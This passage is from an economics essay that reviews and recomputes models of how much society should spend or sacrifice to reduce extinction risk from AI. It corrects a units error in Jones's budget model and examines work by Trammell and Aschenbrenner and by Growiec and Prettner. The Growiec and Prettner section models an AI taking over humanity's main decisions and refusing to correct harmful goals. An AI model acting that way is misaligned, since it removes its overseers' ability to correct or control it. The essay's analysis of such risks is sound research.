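The 65% depends on the chosen ranges and on treating every value within a range as equally likely, so it is not the probability that a large budget is justified. These assumptions imply only a 12% chance that the risk is below 0.24%, though plenty of people think it is. The 8.1% is an average of the budgets people would choose if they already knew the risk and how well spending worked. A government has to pick one budget without knowing either, and the best choice may be quite different from that average.

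### Checking the units

The optimal budget should never exceed willingness to pay, but in Jones's baseline it does. He calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. The optimal budget of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP, and it removes only two-thirds of that risk.

The person in the model consumes $56,000 a year and gives up about $88,000 over the decade to reduce their risk of death from 1% to 0.67%. At $6.8 million per life, that reduction is worth about $23,000. Without discounting or adjustment for age it would be worth $33,000, so those adjustments don't explain why the person gives up $88,000. The 2020 study of Covid also suggests that $88,000 is too much, since it found that people would pay 28% of one year's GDP to avoid a somewhat larger risk entirely.

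The cause appears to be that the model measures income and the value of life in different units. A period lasts T = 10 years, and Jones specifies in a footnote that one year's GDP is 1/T of a period's income, so an income of 1 means ten years of GDP. But he enters the value of life as 180 single years of consumption. In units of ten-year income, it should be 18.

The mismatch is easiest to see in the approximation that he uses to explain the result:

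s ≈ willingness to pay − 1/(ξT) = 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40

The 0.60 is a share of one year's GDP, while the 0.20 is a share of ten years' GDP. Expressing both as shares of ten years' GDP gives 0.06 − 0.20, which is negative, so the best budget is zero.

The exact equation gives the same answer. Dividing the value of life by ten changes it to

e^(6.93s) = 0.423(1 − s)²

At zero spending, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.423. Increasing s raises the left side and lowers the right, so the two sides are never equal. The first dollar of safety spending buys 42 cents' worth of safety, and each later dollar buys less.

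The result still fails if everything is measured in single years. The value of life can then stay at 180 before the adjustments for age and discounting, but the 6.93 in the exponent has to become 0.693, because spending is in years of GDP instead of decades. At zero spending, the right side is 0.693 × 0.005 × 122, which is 0.423 again. The problem is that the original equation counts ten years of safety spending but only one year of lost consumption.

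The same correction applies to the quick calculation that gave 1.8% of GDP. The value of life should be 18 times a decade's consumption, not 180 times, so the answer falls to 0.18%.

The published version, a chapter in a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, doesn't seem to resolve this. Jones (2025) still concludes in the abstract of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios. The volume's editors, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, give the chapter's baseline as around 16% in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, so the main result remained in the published version.

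The step dates back at least to Jones's draft of January 2025, and his slides from that August repeat the subtraction of 20% from 60%. Neither Chevalier, in her comment, nor Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, raises the issue. The most recent slides, in Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), contain no correction, but they leave out the 15.8% and rely on the simpler argument that avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person. That argument has no units problem, but it gives an upper limit on spending rather than a recommended amount.

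### The budget after the correction

The equation multiplies the risk by the value of life, so dividing either by ten has the same effect. The corrected budget for a 10% risk is therefore the 15.8% that Jones reports for a 1% risk. The other inputs in this table stay at their baseline values, so half of the risk is always removable.

| Risk of extinction over ten years | Original optimum, share of GDP a year | Corrected optimum |
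|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 3% | 27.4% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4% (1% divided by 0.423). Optimal spending then rises quickly, and at a 5% risk it is already far more than any government is likely to consider. The choice of probability therefore matters much more than in the original version, where any risk above about 0.24% justified some spending.

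At a 1% risk, optimal spending falls to zero in all but one of the cases that Jones reports. Of the cases that fall to zero, the closest to justifying any spending is the one in which a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk, where the first dollar buys 98 cents' worth of safety. The exception is the case with modest altruism, in which the country cares about one future generation. The optimum there drops from 29.5% to about 5% of GDP a year, which is still a very large budget, but one that the country could not justify on the purely selfish grounds that Jones emphasises.

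The correction also reduces the share of simulation runs in which some spending is worthwhile, from two in three to roughly one in seven. For a government that has to choose a single budget, the average return on the first dollar is more informative. Across Jones's ranges, that return is about 52 cents, so the best selfish budget is zero. If the range for the risk extends to 10%, the average risk is 5% and the first dollar buys about $2.60 worth of safety.

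A higher value of life could also justify spending at a 1% risk, but it would have to be about $24 million instead of $10 million. No US agency uses a central figure that high. Jones describes $10 million as conservative because it leaves out the benefits that AI might bring. Greater wealth alone couldn't raise the value to $24 million, because with risk aversion of 2, even unlimited consumption makes a year of life only about 22% better. AI would also have to roughly double the years people have left.

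### What the first dollars achieve

Jones's model gives a budget of zero for a 1% risk of extinction, which is hard to believe. It follows from how little he assumes spending lowers the risk. He presents this baseline as cautious, and it is more cautious than it looks. With 330 million people consuming $56,000 each, a year's income in the model is about $18.5 trillion, and spending all of it lowers the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. Even the first dollars, which are the most effective, cost about $53 trillion per percentage point of risk reduction. Each point is worth about $22 trillion, so the spending isn't worthwhile.

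Shulman and Thornley assume that spending $400 billion would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, or $4 trillion per point. Their assumption is about 13 times more favourable, though the comparison is loose because they were considering several kinds of catastrophe. If early AI safety work were anywhere near that effective, some of it would easily be worth funding at a 1% risk.

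The exponential curve makes this hard to represent because it has a single number for effectiveness, which comes from imagining what the country could achieve with its entire GDP. We can learn little from projects on that scale about the value of the first few billion dollars, which could go to the most promising research alone. A curve that started steeply and then flattened would give a small positive budget in many cases where the exponential curve gives zero. The rule of thumb based on an elasticity of 0.01 behaves this way, and its corrected answer of 0.18% of GDP is about $55 billion a year.

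Jones has also proposed a smaller target of $100 billion a year, about 0.3% of GDP. He said in his San Francisco talk that this would be easy to justify on selfish grounds alone, and he repeated the figure in his 2026 slides. Over ten years, the spending would total $1 trillion. If lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth $22 trillion, the spending would have to lower it by about 0.045 points, for example from 1% to 0.955%, to be worth its cost.

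On the curve in Jones's model, $1 trillion would lower the risk by less than 0.02 points, so the corrected model doesn't support the claim. But cutting the risk by one part in 22 with a decade of well-funded work doesn't sound unreasonable. Whether $100 billion a year is justified depends on whether the money can cut the risk that much, and Jones has no data on this. He said in the talk that he didn't know what so much money could be spent on, though he thought a tax on AI chips could help give safety researchers more computing power.

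## Models in which safety is paid for with slower growth

Jones's budget model leaves out the possibility that advanced AI could make people much richer, which is the main reason to build it. If AI brings both fast growth and a risk of extinction, a society can make itself safer by using less of it or by waiting. This requires no public spending, but it leaves people poorer than they could have been. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for the growth.

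### How much risk the growth is worth

The working-paper version of *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) begins with a simple case. Each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Without AI, consumption does not grow. All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so society only has to choose how many years' worth of AI to use.

One more year of AI adds 10% to consumption in every future year. It also brings a 1% chance of losing all those years. If a year of life is worth v times a year's consumption, the extra year of AI is worthwhile as long as 1% × v is less than 10%. Society should therefore keep using AI until

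v = growth rate ÷ annual risk = 10

Jones puts v at about 6 today. He values a year of life at $250,000, as in his budget model, but uses a lower figure for consumption, about $40,000 per person. As people get richer, v rises at a rate that depends on risk aversion, theta.

| Theta | Years of AI use | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
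| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With log utility, v grows only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to rise 55-fold before v reaches 10. In that case, society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With theta at 2, v is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today, so v reaches 10 once consumption has risen 57%.

Doubling the annual risk to 2% lowers the ratio to 5. This is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on, even with log utility. But this result is sensitive to v. With log utility and the budget model's lower v of about 4.5, society would use AI for five years and accept a total risk of nearly 10%.

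Poorer people should be willing to accept more risk for faster growth. With theta at 2, the average American would accept an annual risk of up to 1.7% for 10% growth, while someone who consumes half as much would accept up to 4%.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it. Adoption brings an immediate, one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes unlimited at once (a "singularity"). AI may also halve the death rate. The table gives the highest extinction risk that society should accept.

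| Theta | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When theta is 2, going from 10% growth to infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, because utility is already close to its ceiling. Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk by 24 points.

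Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Someone who has a 1% chance of dying each year, and discounts the future by another 1% a year, has a discounted life expectancy of 50 years (1 ÷ 0.02). Halving the death rate raises that to 67 years (1 ÷ 0.015). A 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as a certain 50, so longer life alone justifies a 25% risk of catastrophe. Higher consumption accounts for the rest of the acceptable risk.

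Caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk from a singularity that doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it for one that does. When Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, with theta at 2, the acceptable risk without longer lives falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because society has more to lose. With longer lives, it rises from 30% to 91%.

The 91% figure depends on counting people who don't exist yet. In the model, a lower death rate with an unchanged birth rate makes the population grow faster forever. Someone who cared only about their own survival would accept a risk of at most roughly 50%, because their life expectancy would only double, from 100 to 200 years. Even the figures near 30% assume that AI will bring an enormous medical advance that people can't get any other way.

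### The price of a delay

A society that turns down AI today can still adopt it later, when safety research may have made it less dangerous. Jones acknowledges that his models omit this option. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an online post extending Jones's paper, includes a pause for safety work and lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI.

Ordinary growth makes AI less attractive. With 10% growth, a 1% annual risk and nearly logarithmic utility, it shortens the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15. With theta at 2 or 3, the best period falls to zero.

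Houlden then considers a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, for an AI that would bring 30% growth. He finds the pause worthwhile only when theta is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. Otherwise, the loss from postponing growth is greater than the gain in safety.

He also calculated the best length of pause if risk falls by 10% or 20% a year during the pause. His original table favoured pausing in only a few cases. In August 2025 he added a note explaining that an error had made his code settle on local optima, which are better than nearby alternatives but not necessarily the best overall. With the corrected code, a pause is best in additional cases. He left the old table in place, and it understates the case for pausing.

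Jones's second model also implies when delaying AI is worthwhile. Suppose theta is 2, AI would bring 10% growth, and the one-time risk is 1%. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 0.82%. If AI would also halve the death rate, the year has to lower the risk to about 0.36%, because some people whom AI would have saved die during the delay.

A year's delay would therefore cost 330 million Americans about $8 trillion in the first case and $38 trillion in the second, valued at what an extra dollar is worth to people now. Spending $100 billion on research would be far better value if it could lower the risk by the same amount. But some research may depend more on time than on money, and delay costs much less if AI wouldn't raise growth so much.

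Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures the AI services that customers go without for the sake of safety. In this model, an AI company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development schedule some months late. Its computing power keeps growing during the delay, so the original schedule takes a smaller share of its chips and leaves more for safety.

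The numbers are based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose worked example has a 75% chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed. Gan limits the monthly risk and allows each stage of development to be delayed by at most a year. If safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet both limits, the plan cuts the risk to 8% and costs customers 13% of the value of five years of services. If safety research is as productive as the forecasters' judgments imply, a cheaper version costs 4.1%.

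Almost anyone would accept that trade if the risk were 75% and research could lower it that far. But the benefit of a delay is harder to estimate than the lost growth because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk.

### A rising share of output for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, look at the whole future instead of a single decision about AI. They assume that technology makes society richer and more dangerous, and that society can give up some consumption to lower the danger. The annual risk of existential catastrophe, or hazard rate, is

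δ = δ̄A^α x^β

A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that society could consume. Society consumes a share x of that maximum and gives up the rest, 1 − x, for safety. δ̄ sets the overall scale of the risk, and β measures how strongly the risk responds to x. If α is positive, better technology raises the risk when x stays the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so society can lower the risk by holding consumption steady and devoting all further growth to safety.

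Once it is worth giving up any consumption at all, the best policy satisfies

C^(1−θ) = δβv

where C is consumption and v is now the value of civilisation's whole future. The left side is the benefit of consuming slightly more, in proportion to what people already consume. The right side is the expected loss from the extra risk. With theta above 1, the left side shrinks as people get richer, while v rises towards an upper limit. The two sides can stay equal only if the hazard rate falls. At a theta of 1.5, it must eventually halve each time consumption quadruples.

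A poor society has urgent uses for its money and a less valuable future to protect, so it accepts more danger as technology improves. Once it is rich, it gains little from further consumption and would lose a great deal in a catastrophe, so the hazard rate rises at first and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for inequality and pollution.

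In their numerical example, θ is 1.5, α is 1, β is 2, technology grows by 2% a year, and today's hazard rate is about 0.1% a year. Starting in 2024, their formula for the best policy gives roughly the following path.

| Year | Potential consumption (2024 = 1) | Share given up for safety | Actual consumption (2024 = 1) | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.11% |
| 2049 | 1.6 | 0% | 1.6 | 0.18% |
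| 2099 | 4.5 | 46% | 2.4 | 0.14% |
| 2149 | 12 | 71% | 3.5 | 0.11% |
| 2199 | 33 | 84% | 5.2 | 0.09% |

The share approaches 100% in the very long run, yet consumption still grows by about 0.8% a year. Even with this policy, there is about a 35% chance that a catastrophe eventually happens. If theta were 1 or less, a catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually, because the hazard rate would not fall fast enough.

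The model's result of zero spending today is not evidence against spending now. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α and β partly to make the turning point easy to see, and they call it potentially unappealing that society does nothing while the risk rises. As in Jones's later model, spending is zero because the first dollars are not effective enough. When Trammell and Aschenbrenner change the formula to make those dollars extremely effective, spending starts immediately and rises smoothly.

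### When faster growth lowers total risk

The chance of surviving indefinitely depends on total risk, which is the hazard rate added up over all future years. If the danger comes from technologies that already exist, faster growth shortens the time society spends at each dangerous stage. It also makes people rich enough to pay for safety sooner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology suddenly leaps ten years ahead. The annual risk is higher straight after the leap, but society skips ten years of exposure, so its chance of long-run survival rises slightly, from about 65% to 65.7%.

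The danger may come from developing new technologies rather than from having them, in which case stopping development altogether is safest. If development continues, the effect of faster progress on total risk depends on how much it raises the annual risk. If 10% faster progress raises the annual risk by 10%, total risk stays the same, because society faces the higher risk for a correspondingly shorter time. If the annual risk rises by more than that, faster growth is more dangerous, at least before society starts paying for safety.

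Once society is paying for safety, it responds to faster progress by taking more precautions. With the inputs in the example above, a brief acceleration then lowers total risk unless the percentage increase in annual risk is at least about five times the percentage increase in the speed of progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect because it assumes that one precaution can cover any number of simultaneous experiments. That assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater but not for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

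In a rewritten version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, took the paper as a case against slowing down in general. That goes too far, especially for AI. The 2024 version is explicitly not an argument against regulating risky technologies, and its main result concerns all technologies advancing together. That result does not cover speeding up AI while the tools for controlling it improve at their old pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of this kind, in which safety improves only with the passage of time and faster technological growth reduces the chance of survival to zero.

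The link between wealth and safety may also be weaker than in these models. On an Epoch AI podcast, Trammell said new goods could make richer people less willing to give up consumption for safety. If there is always something new worth buying, extra money keeps its value for longer.

### From these models to a safety budget

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the share of output given up for safety covers much more than safety spending. It includes everything people forgo for safety, such as profitable products that regulators ban. A government could carry out the model's optimal policy with strict rules and very little public spending.

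The share also depends heavily on β, which measures how effective the sacrifices are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner estimate it from Shulman and Thornley's programme, which would cost about 0.064% of world consumption over the decade and remove about 5.4% of the risk. Those figures imply a β of at least about 87, rather than 2.

With β at 87 and the other inputs unchanged, the best share of consumption to give up is about 3.5% today, or around $2.5 trillion a year worldwide, and 7% in a century. Better value for money therefore brings spending forward but keeps it from taking over most of the economy, at least in this century or the next. The $2.5 trillion is hardly a usable target, because it depends on returns to spending following the same curve far beyond Shulman and Thornley's programme, so that giving up 3.5% of consumption removes about 95% of the risk.

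Jones's limits on acceptable risk don't translate directly into a budget either. Suppose the limit is 4.9% and the actual risk is 10%. A society that could refuse AI should refuse it, and research that lowered the risk to 8% would be worthless unless it led to further reductions. If companies are going to build the AI anyway, the same research lowers the chance of losing everything by two percentage points. The case for safety spending is therefore stronger when governments can't stop development, a situation Jones's planner never faces.

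Both models assume that one decision-maker acts for everyone. A commenter in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected to this assumption in an early draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, arguing that fear of conquest can lead countries to fund dangerous technology however rich they are. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that society may fail to respond in time if an AI's values become fixed before anyone recognises the danger.

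The people who bear the risk may also not be the ones who benefit. In the model in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), sufficiently risk-averse households that can't buy stakes in AI companies lose little from slower AI growth, and would block AI development even when the winners gain enough to compensate the losers.

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, adds a race between two teams to Jones's first model. With log utility, the planner would use AI for 40 years and accept a 33% risk of extinction. In the race, the loser gets 70% of the winner's consumption, and the leader has half the head start it would need to stop safely at that point. The leader uses AI for the equivalent of about 139 years, and the risk rises to about 75%. In such a race, spending to help rivals trust each other could be worth more than spending on research, but neither Jones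 nor Trammell and Aschenbrenner put a price on it.

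## Growiec and Prettner's price for a future without AI extinction risk

In the April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, economists in Warsaw and Vienna, take up Jones's question of how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. They also ask how much people would give up to make AI safe if nobody can stop it from being built. They find that it would be worth giving up 87.5% of all consumption forever to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

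The price depends mostly on two assumptions. One is that safe AI would make consumption grow by 30% a year. The other, which the paper never states, is that life would still be worth living on little more than a dollar a year.

### The possible futures

Growiec and Prettner are concerned with "transformative" AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. They give it four chances to go wrong or right:

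- p₁ is the chance that such AI arrives.
- p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the world's main decisions.
- p₃ is the chance that its goals are incompatible with human flourishing when it takes over.
- p₄ is the chance that its goals are good at first but it refuses to correct them when they later turn out to be harmful.

The probability of doom is then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four chances are 50%, the first term is 12.5% and the second is 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Nobody had asked experts for the four numbers separately, so Growiec and Prettner chose their own values to roughly match well-known overall estimates.

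In Growiec and Prettner's model, growth takes off only after an AI takeover, because human decision-makers would otherwise slow it down. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year, as it has in the past. After one, the economy can grow as fast as the stock of computers and robots, which they estimate at 20–30% a year based on past trends. In the good version of this future, which they call "cornucopia", AI runs the economy for humanity's benefit and never causes extinction.

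In the bad versions, a misaligned AI kills everyone immediately, while an AI that refuses correction does so later, usually 50 years after the takeover. Growiec and Prettner also consider a risk that builds up as the economy grows, for example through pollution that the AI doesn't take seriously.

This setup leaves out a future in which AI greatly speeds up growth while people stay in charge. Growiec and Prettner think competition would push companies and governments to hand control to AI, but if they are wrong, society could have much of the growth without accepting the extinction risk.

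### Consumption given up forever

Growiec and Prettner price safety by finding the cut in consumption that would make a guaranteed cornucopia only as good as the risky future. The cut is the same percentage every year and never ends.

Growiec and Prettner report prices only for log utility (theta of 1), where extra wealth never stops being valuable. They say that with a higher theta, people would give up almost everything. The table also assumes a 3% discount rate and 30% growth.

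| Risk that people pay to remove | Share of consumption given up every year |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction 100 years after the takeover | 92% |
| 10% chance of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| 10% chance immediately, then a 10% chance after 50 years | 93.9% |
| 1% chance immediately, then a 1% chance after 50 years | 25% |

Growiec and Prettner put American consumption at about $18.8 trillion in 2023, so the 87.5% would come to $16.5 trillion a year for the United States alone, and the 25% to $4.7 trillion.

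The 87.5% follows from a short calculation. With log utility, a year's well-being is the logarithm of consumption, measured from the level at which life has no value. The published tables imply that people start at 47,000 times that level, and the logarithm of 47,000 is 10.76. Growth of 30%, discounted at 3%, adds another 10 (0.30 ÷ 0.03), so well-being in an average year in cornucopia is 20.76. A 10% chance of losing everything lowers that by a tenth, or 2.08. Dividing consumption by about 8 lowers its logarithm by the same amount and leaves people with 12.5% of their consumption.

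(Anyone checking this against the paper should know that its formula for the price uses the symbol for a world without a takeover. The tables come out right only if that symbol stands for cornucopia.)

Fast growth makes paying 87.5% of consumption less of a sacrifice than it sounds. At 30% growth, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, so people who pay are back at their starting level by then. In effect, they accept a seven-year delay in becoming much richer. After 20 years, they consume about 50 times as much as they did at the start.

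The timing also doesn't suit a safety budget, because the payments begin at the takeover and Growiec and Prettner insist that researchers must solve the safety problem before then. If the takeover were ten years away and people had to pay during those ten years instead, they would give up 99.7% of their consumption on the same assumptions. An American who now consumes $56,000 a year would be left with about $150 a year.

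### How much risk would be acceptable

If society can still refuse AI, the alternative to the risky future is a safe world with 1.75% growth. Growiec and Prettner calculate the highest chance of immediate extinction at which accepting AI is still worthwhile. With 3% discounting and 30% growth with AI, the limit is 45% for log utility but only 0.28% when theta is 1.5, their preferred value. One passage in the paper misprints the second figure as 0.0028%, but the table gives 0.0028 as a proportion, which is 0.28%.

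*The Economics of Transformative AI*, a set of seminar slides from February 2026 (Growiec, 2026), still used a theta of 2 and put the highest acceptable risk at about 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The later change to a preferred theta of 1.5 made the acceptable risk more than 200 times larger.

Growiec and Prettner also find that AI would be worth having even if it were certain to kill everyone, as long as that happened at least 196 years after the takeover. This restates their 0.28% result. At a 3% discount rate, everything that happens after 196 years makes up about 0.28% of the value of the future, so losing it for certain is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. Someone who gave equal weight to every generation would find both results unacceptable.

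Growiec and Prettner conclude that society should never accept the gamble when theta is 1.5 and the risk builds up with consumption. That can't be strictly true. If the link between consumption and risk is weak enough, the risky future is almost the same as cornucopia, which is better than a world without AI. With their inputs, the gamble becomes worthwhile once the starting annual risk is as low as about 0.004%. They probably missed this in their numerical search because the number is so small.

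Growiec and Prettner's result for log utility has a related problem. They report that people would give up nearly all consumption to avoid risks that are "already close to zero", but in their central case the annual risk starts at nearly 1% and keeps rising. Humanity would then last only about 50 years on average, which most people would pay a lot to avoid.

### The level at which life has no value

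The paper's utility function is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

where C is consumption. Being dead has a utility of zero, and so does being alive with C equal to 1. Growiec and Prettner describe this level as a subsistence minimum, below which a person dies. They don't say how far above it people are when AI takes over, but their results reveal it. For log utility, the acceptable risk is

(0.30 − 0.0175)/(0.03 × log C₀ + 0.30)

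where C₀ is starting consumption. The published figure of 45.4% requires a C₀ of about 47,000, and the same value also reproduces the 0.28% and the 87.5%.

Growiec and Prettner appear to have entered American consumption in dollars, which would put the subsistence minimum at one dollar a year. If average consumption is $56,000, as in Jones's budget model, the minimum is $1.19 a year, which is too little to survive on.

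With log utility this matters only moderately, but when theta is above 1 it determines the answer, because utility then has an upper limit. At a theta of 1.5, that limit is 2. Someone with 47,000 times the minimum already has a utility of 1.991, so even infinite wealth would make their life less than half a percent better, and it makes no sense to risk much for that.

If people instead start at 20 times the minimum, their utility is 1.55, and infinite wealth would make life 29% better. They have much more to gain from AI and should accept a much larger risk to get it. The table shows how the main results change, with the same 3% discount rate and 30% growth.

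| Result | Start at 47,000 times the minimum | Start at 20 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable immediate risk, theta of 1 | 45% | 72% |
| Acceptable immediate risk, theta of 1.5 | 0.28% | 14% |
| Acceptable immediate risk, theta of 2 | 0.001% | 2.7% |
| Consumption given up to avoid a 10% immediate risk, theta of 1 | 87.5% | 72.7% |
| Consumption given up to avoid 1% now and 1% after 50 years, theta of 1 | 25% | 17.5% |

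Evidence on what people pay for safety favours the second column. With a theta of 1.5 and a starting point of 47,000 times the minimum, a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption. That is $24 million a year for the average American, or close to $1 billion for someone with 40 years left. US agencies value a statistical life at between $10 million and $15 million. With a starting point of 20 times the minimum, a year of life is worth about 7 times annual consumption, close to the 6 that Jones uses. The same 40 years are then worth about $16 million.

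The starting point also explains almost all of the disagreement with Jones. In his model, a 4.9% risk is acceptable in exchange for 10% growth when theta is 2. Growiec and Prettner's formula also gives 4.9% when it uses his value of life, discount rate, death rate and ordinary growth rate. Changing only the starting point to 47,000 lowers the acceptable risk to 0.0007%.

One objection to 20 is that it implies life has no value on $2,800 a year, yet many people live on less and plainly want to go on living. A minimum of a dollar a day may be easier to defend. At a theta of 1.5, it gives an acceptable risk of about 5%, but it also implies a value of a statistical life of $51 million, several times what the agencies use. The formula has too few parameters to fit both the choices of American workers and the desire of very poor people to go on living. Still, any minimum that people could survive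 on gives an acceptable risk far above 0.28%.

The price of safety is much less sensitive. At a theta of 1.5, people who start at 20 times the minimum would still give up 92% of consumption to avoid a 10% risk. The price is high mainly because growth is fast. With log utility and the same starting point, lowering growth from 30% to the ordinary 1.75% cuts the price from 72.7% to about 30%.

Under those last assumptions, removing one percentage point of risk is worth 3.5% of consumption a year. For the United States, that has a present value of about $22 trillion, the same as in Jones's budget model. The match is partly luck, because the two calculations use different discounting and cover different lengths of time. But it suggests that Growiec and Prettner's enormous prices come from the future wealth they expect and the very low minimum, rather than from a danger other economists have overlooked.

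### From a price to a budget

Growiec and Prettner call the underinvestment in AI safety "colossal". They say people would pay at least 10% of consumption each year even on the estimate of AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of doom below 0.01%. They represent his view by setting p₃ and p₄ at 1% each, which gives the 25% price in their central case.

But those are the chances of disaster once AI has taken over. In the same example, Growiec and Prettner give transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving and a 1% chance of then taking over, so the overall chance of a takeover is 0.5%. If people had to pay whether or not a takeover happened, they would be willing to give up about 0.14% of consumption, not 25%. That is still about $100 billion a year worldwide, a large amount for someone who thinks the danger is negligible.

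Unlike Jones's budget model, Growiec and Prettner's has no function linking spending to risk. It assumes that people pay and the risk disappears, so none of these figures is an optimal safety budget.

The spending figures are also old. Growiec and Prettner take them mainly from Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a 2022 profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Hilton estimated that the world spent around $50 million in 2020 on reducing the worst risks from AI, and billions on making AI more capable. He first estimated that about 300 people worked directly on the problem (90% confidence interval 100 to 1,500). Growiec and Prettner use a later figure of 400 and add an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. They acknowledge that the number of safety researchers has surely risen since then, but say the same of capabilities researchers.

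Even so, the $50 million that society spent on safety in 2020 was probably too little. At $22 trillion per percentage point, another $50 million would have been worth spending for Americans alone if it had a one-in-44-million chance of preventing extinction. But the model can't show whether society should have spent ten times or ten thousand times as much, and it is even less informative about 2026 because safety spending has since grown.

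Growiec and Prettner acknowledge several limitations. They fix the growth rate instead of working out the best one, and don't let it vary after the takeover. They also keep the discount rate constant, although longer lives might make people more patient. Finally, they use theta for both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to accept less now for more later, so the model can't represent someone who is very cautious about extinction but happy to wait for higher consumption.

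Growiec and Prettner also mention longer lives as a possible benefit of AI, and agree that this would make the gamble more attractive. They reply that AI adds far more extinction risk than it could remove, since asteroids, supervolcanoes and the like are so unlikely to wipe out humanity. That reply doesn't cover ordinary deaths from disease and old age, which made a large difference in Jones's model.

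*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a companion paper by Growiec and Prettner, argues that the greater the threat of extinction, the weaker the incentive to invest in avoiding it. The model of AI takeover shows one way this can happen. A constant risk of extinction from other causes works like a higher discount rate, because people may not live to enjoy the future they are paying to protect. If that risk were 2% a year, the effective discount rate would rise from 3% to 5%, and the price of avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction from AI would fall from 87.5% of consumption to 81%.

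## Valuing prevention as insurance against rare disasters

Like Growiec and Prettner, economists who study wars, depressions and pandemics measure the value of safety as the share of consumption that society would give up permanently. They treat prevention as insurance, with society paying that share every year to avoid the disaster entirely. In most of their models, a society without this insurance survives the disaster and may go through several.

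### Premiums for economic disasters

This work began as an attempt to explain why shares have earned far more than safe bonds over the long run, when ordinary recessions seem too mild to account for the difference. Barro's *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006) argued that investors fear something much worse. From that century's economic collapses, Barro estimated a 1.5–2% chance each year of a disaster that cuts GDP per person by at least 15%. His later work used a frequency of 1.7% a year and an average loss of 29%. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) reports that he concluded removing the uncertainty would be worth about 20% of GDP.

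The expected loss in any one year is about 0.5% of consumption (1.7% × 29%). The premium is much larger because a disaster lowers consumption in every later year, and because people value an extra dollar more after a disaster has made them poorer.

Barro's evidence comes mostly from the two world wars and the Great Depression. To avoid relying on so few cases, Pindyck and Wang (2009), in *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, used American financial data for 1947 to 2008 to infer what pattern of shocks would explain share price movements. They estimated that a shock occurs every 1.4 years and destroys 4% of the country's capital on average, with a 1.7% chance each year of losing 15% or more.

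On those figures, people would accept a permanent tax of about 7% of consumption to ensure that no shock ever destroyed more than 15% of capital. They would pay only 0.8% to cap losses at 25%, because larger shocks are rare, and about 52% to eliminate sudden shocks.

These premiums are probably too high. In the same model, people would pay 44% of consumption to eliminate ordinary economic fluctuations, which is hard to believe when American consumption varies by only 2–2.5% a year. Pindyck and Wang get this result partly because they measure risk by the stock market, which is far more volatile than consumption. They also assume that the economy never recovers from its losses, but research cited by Martin and Pindyck found that countries recover about half on average.

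### The premium for one catastrophe

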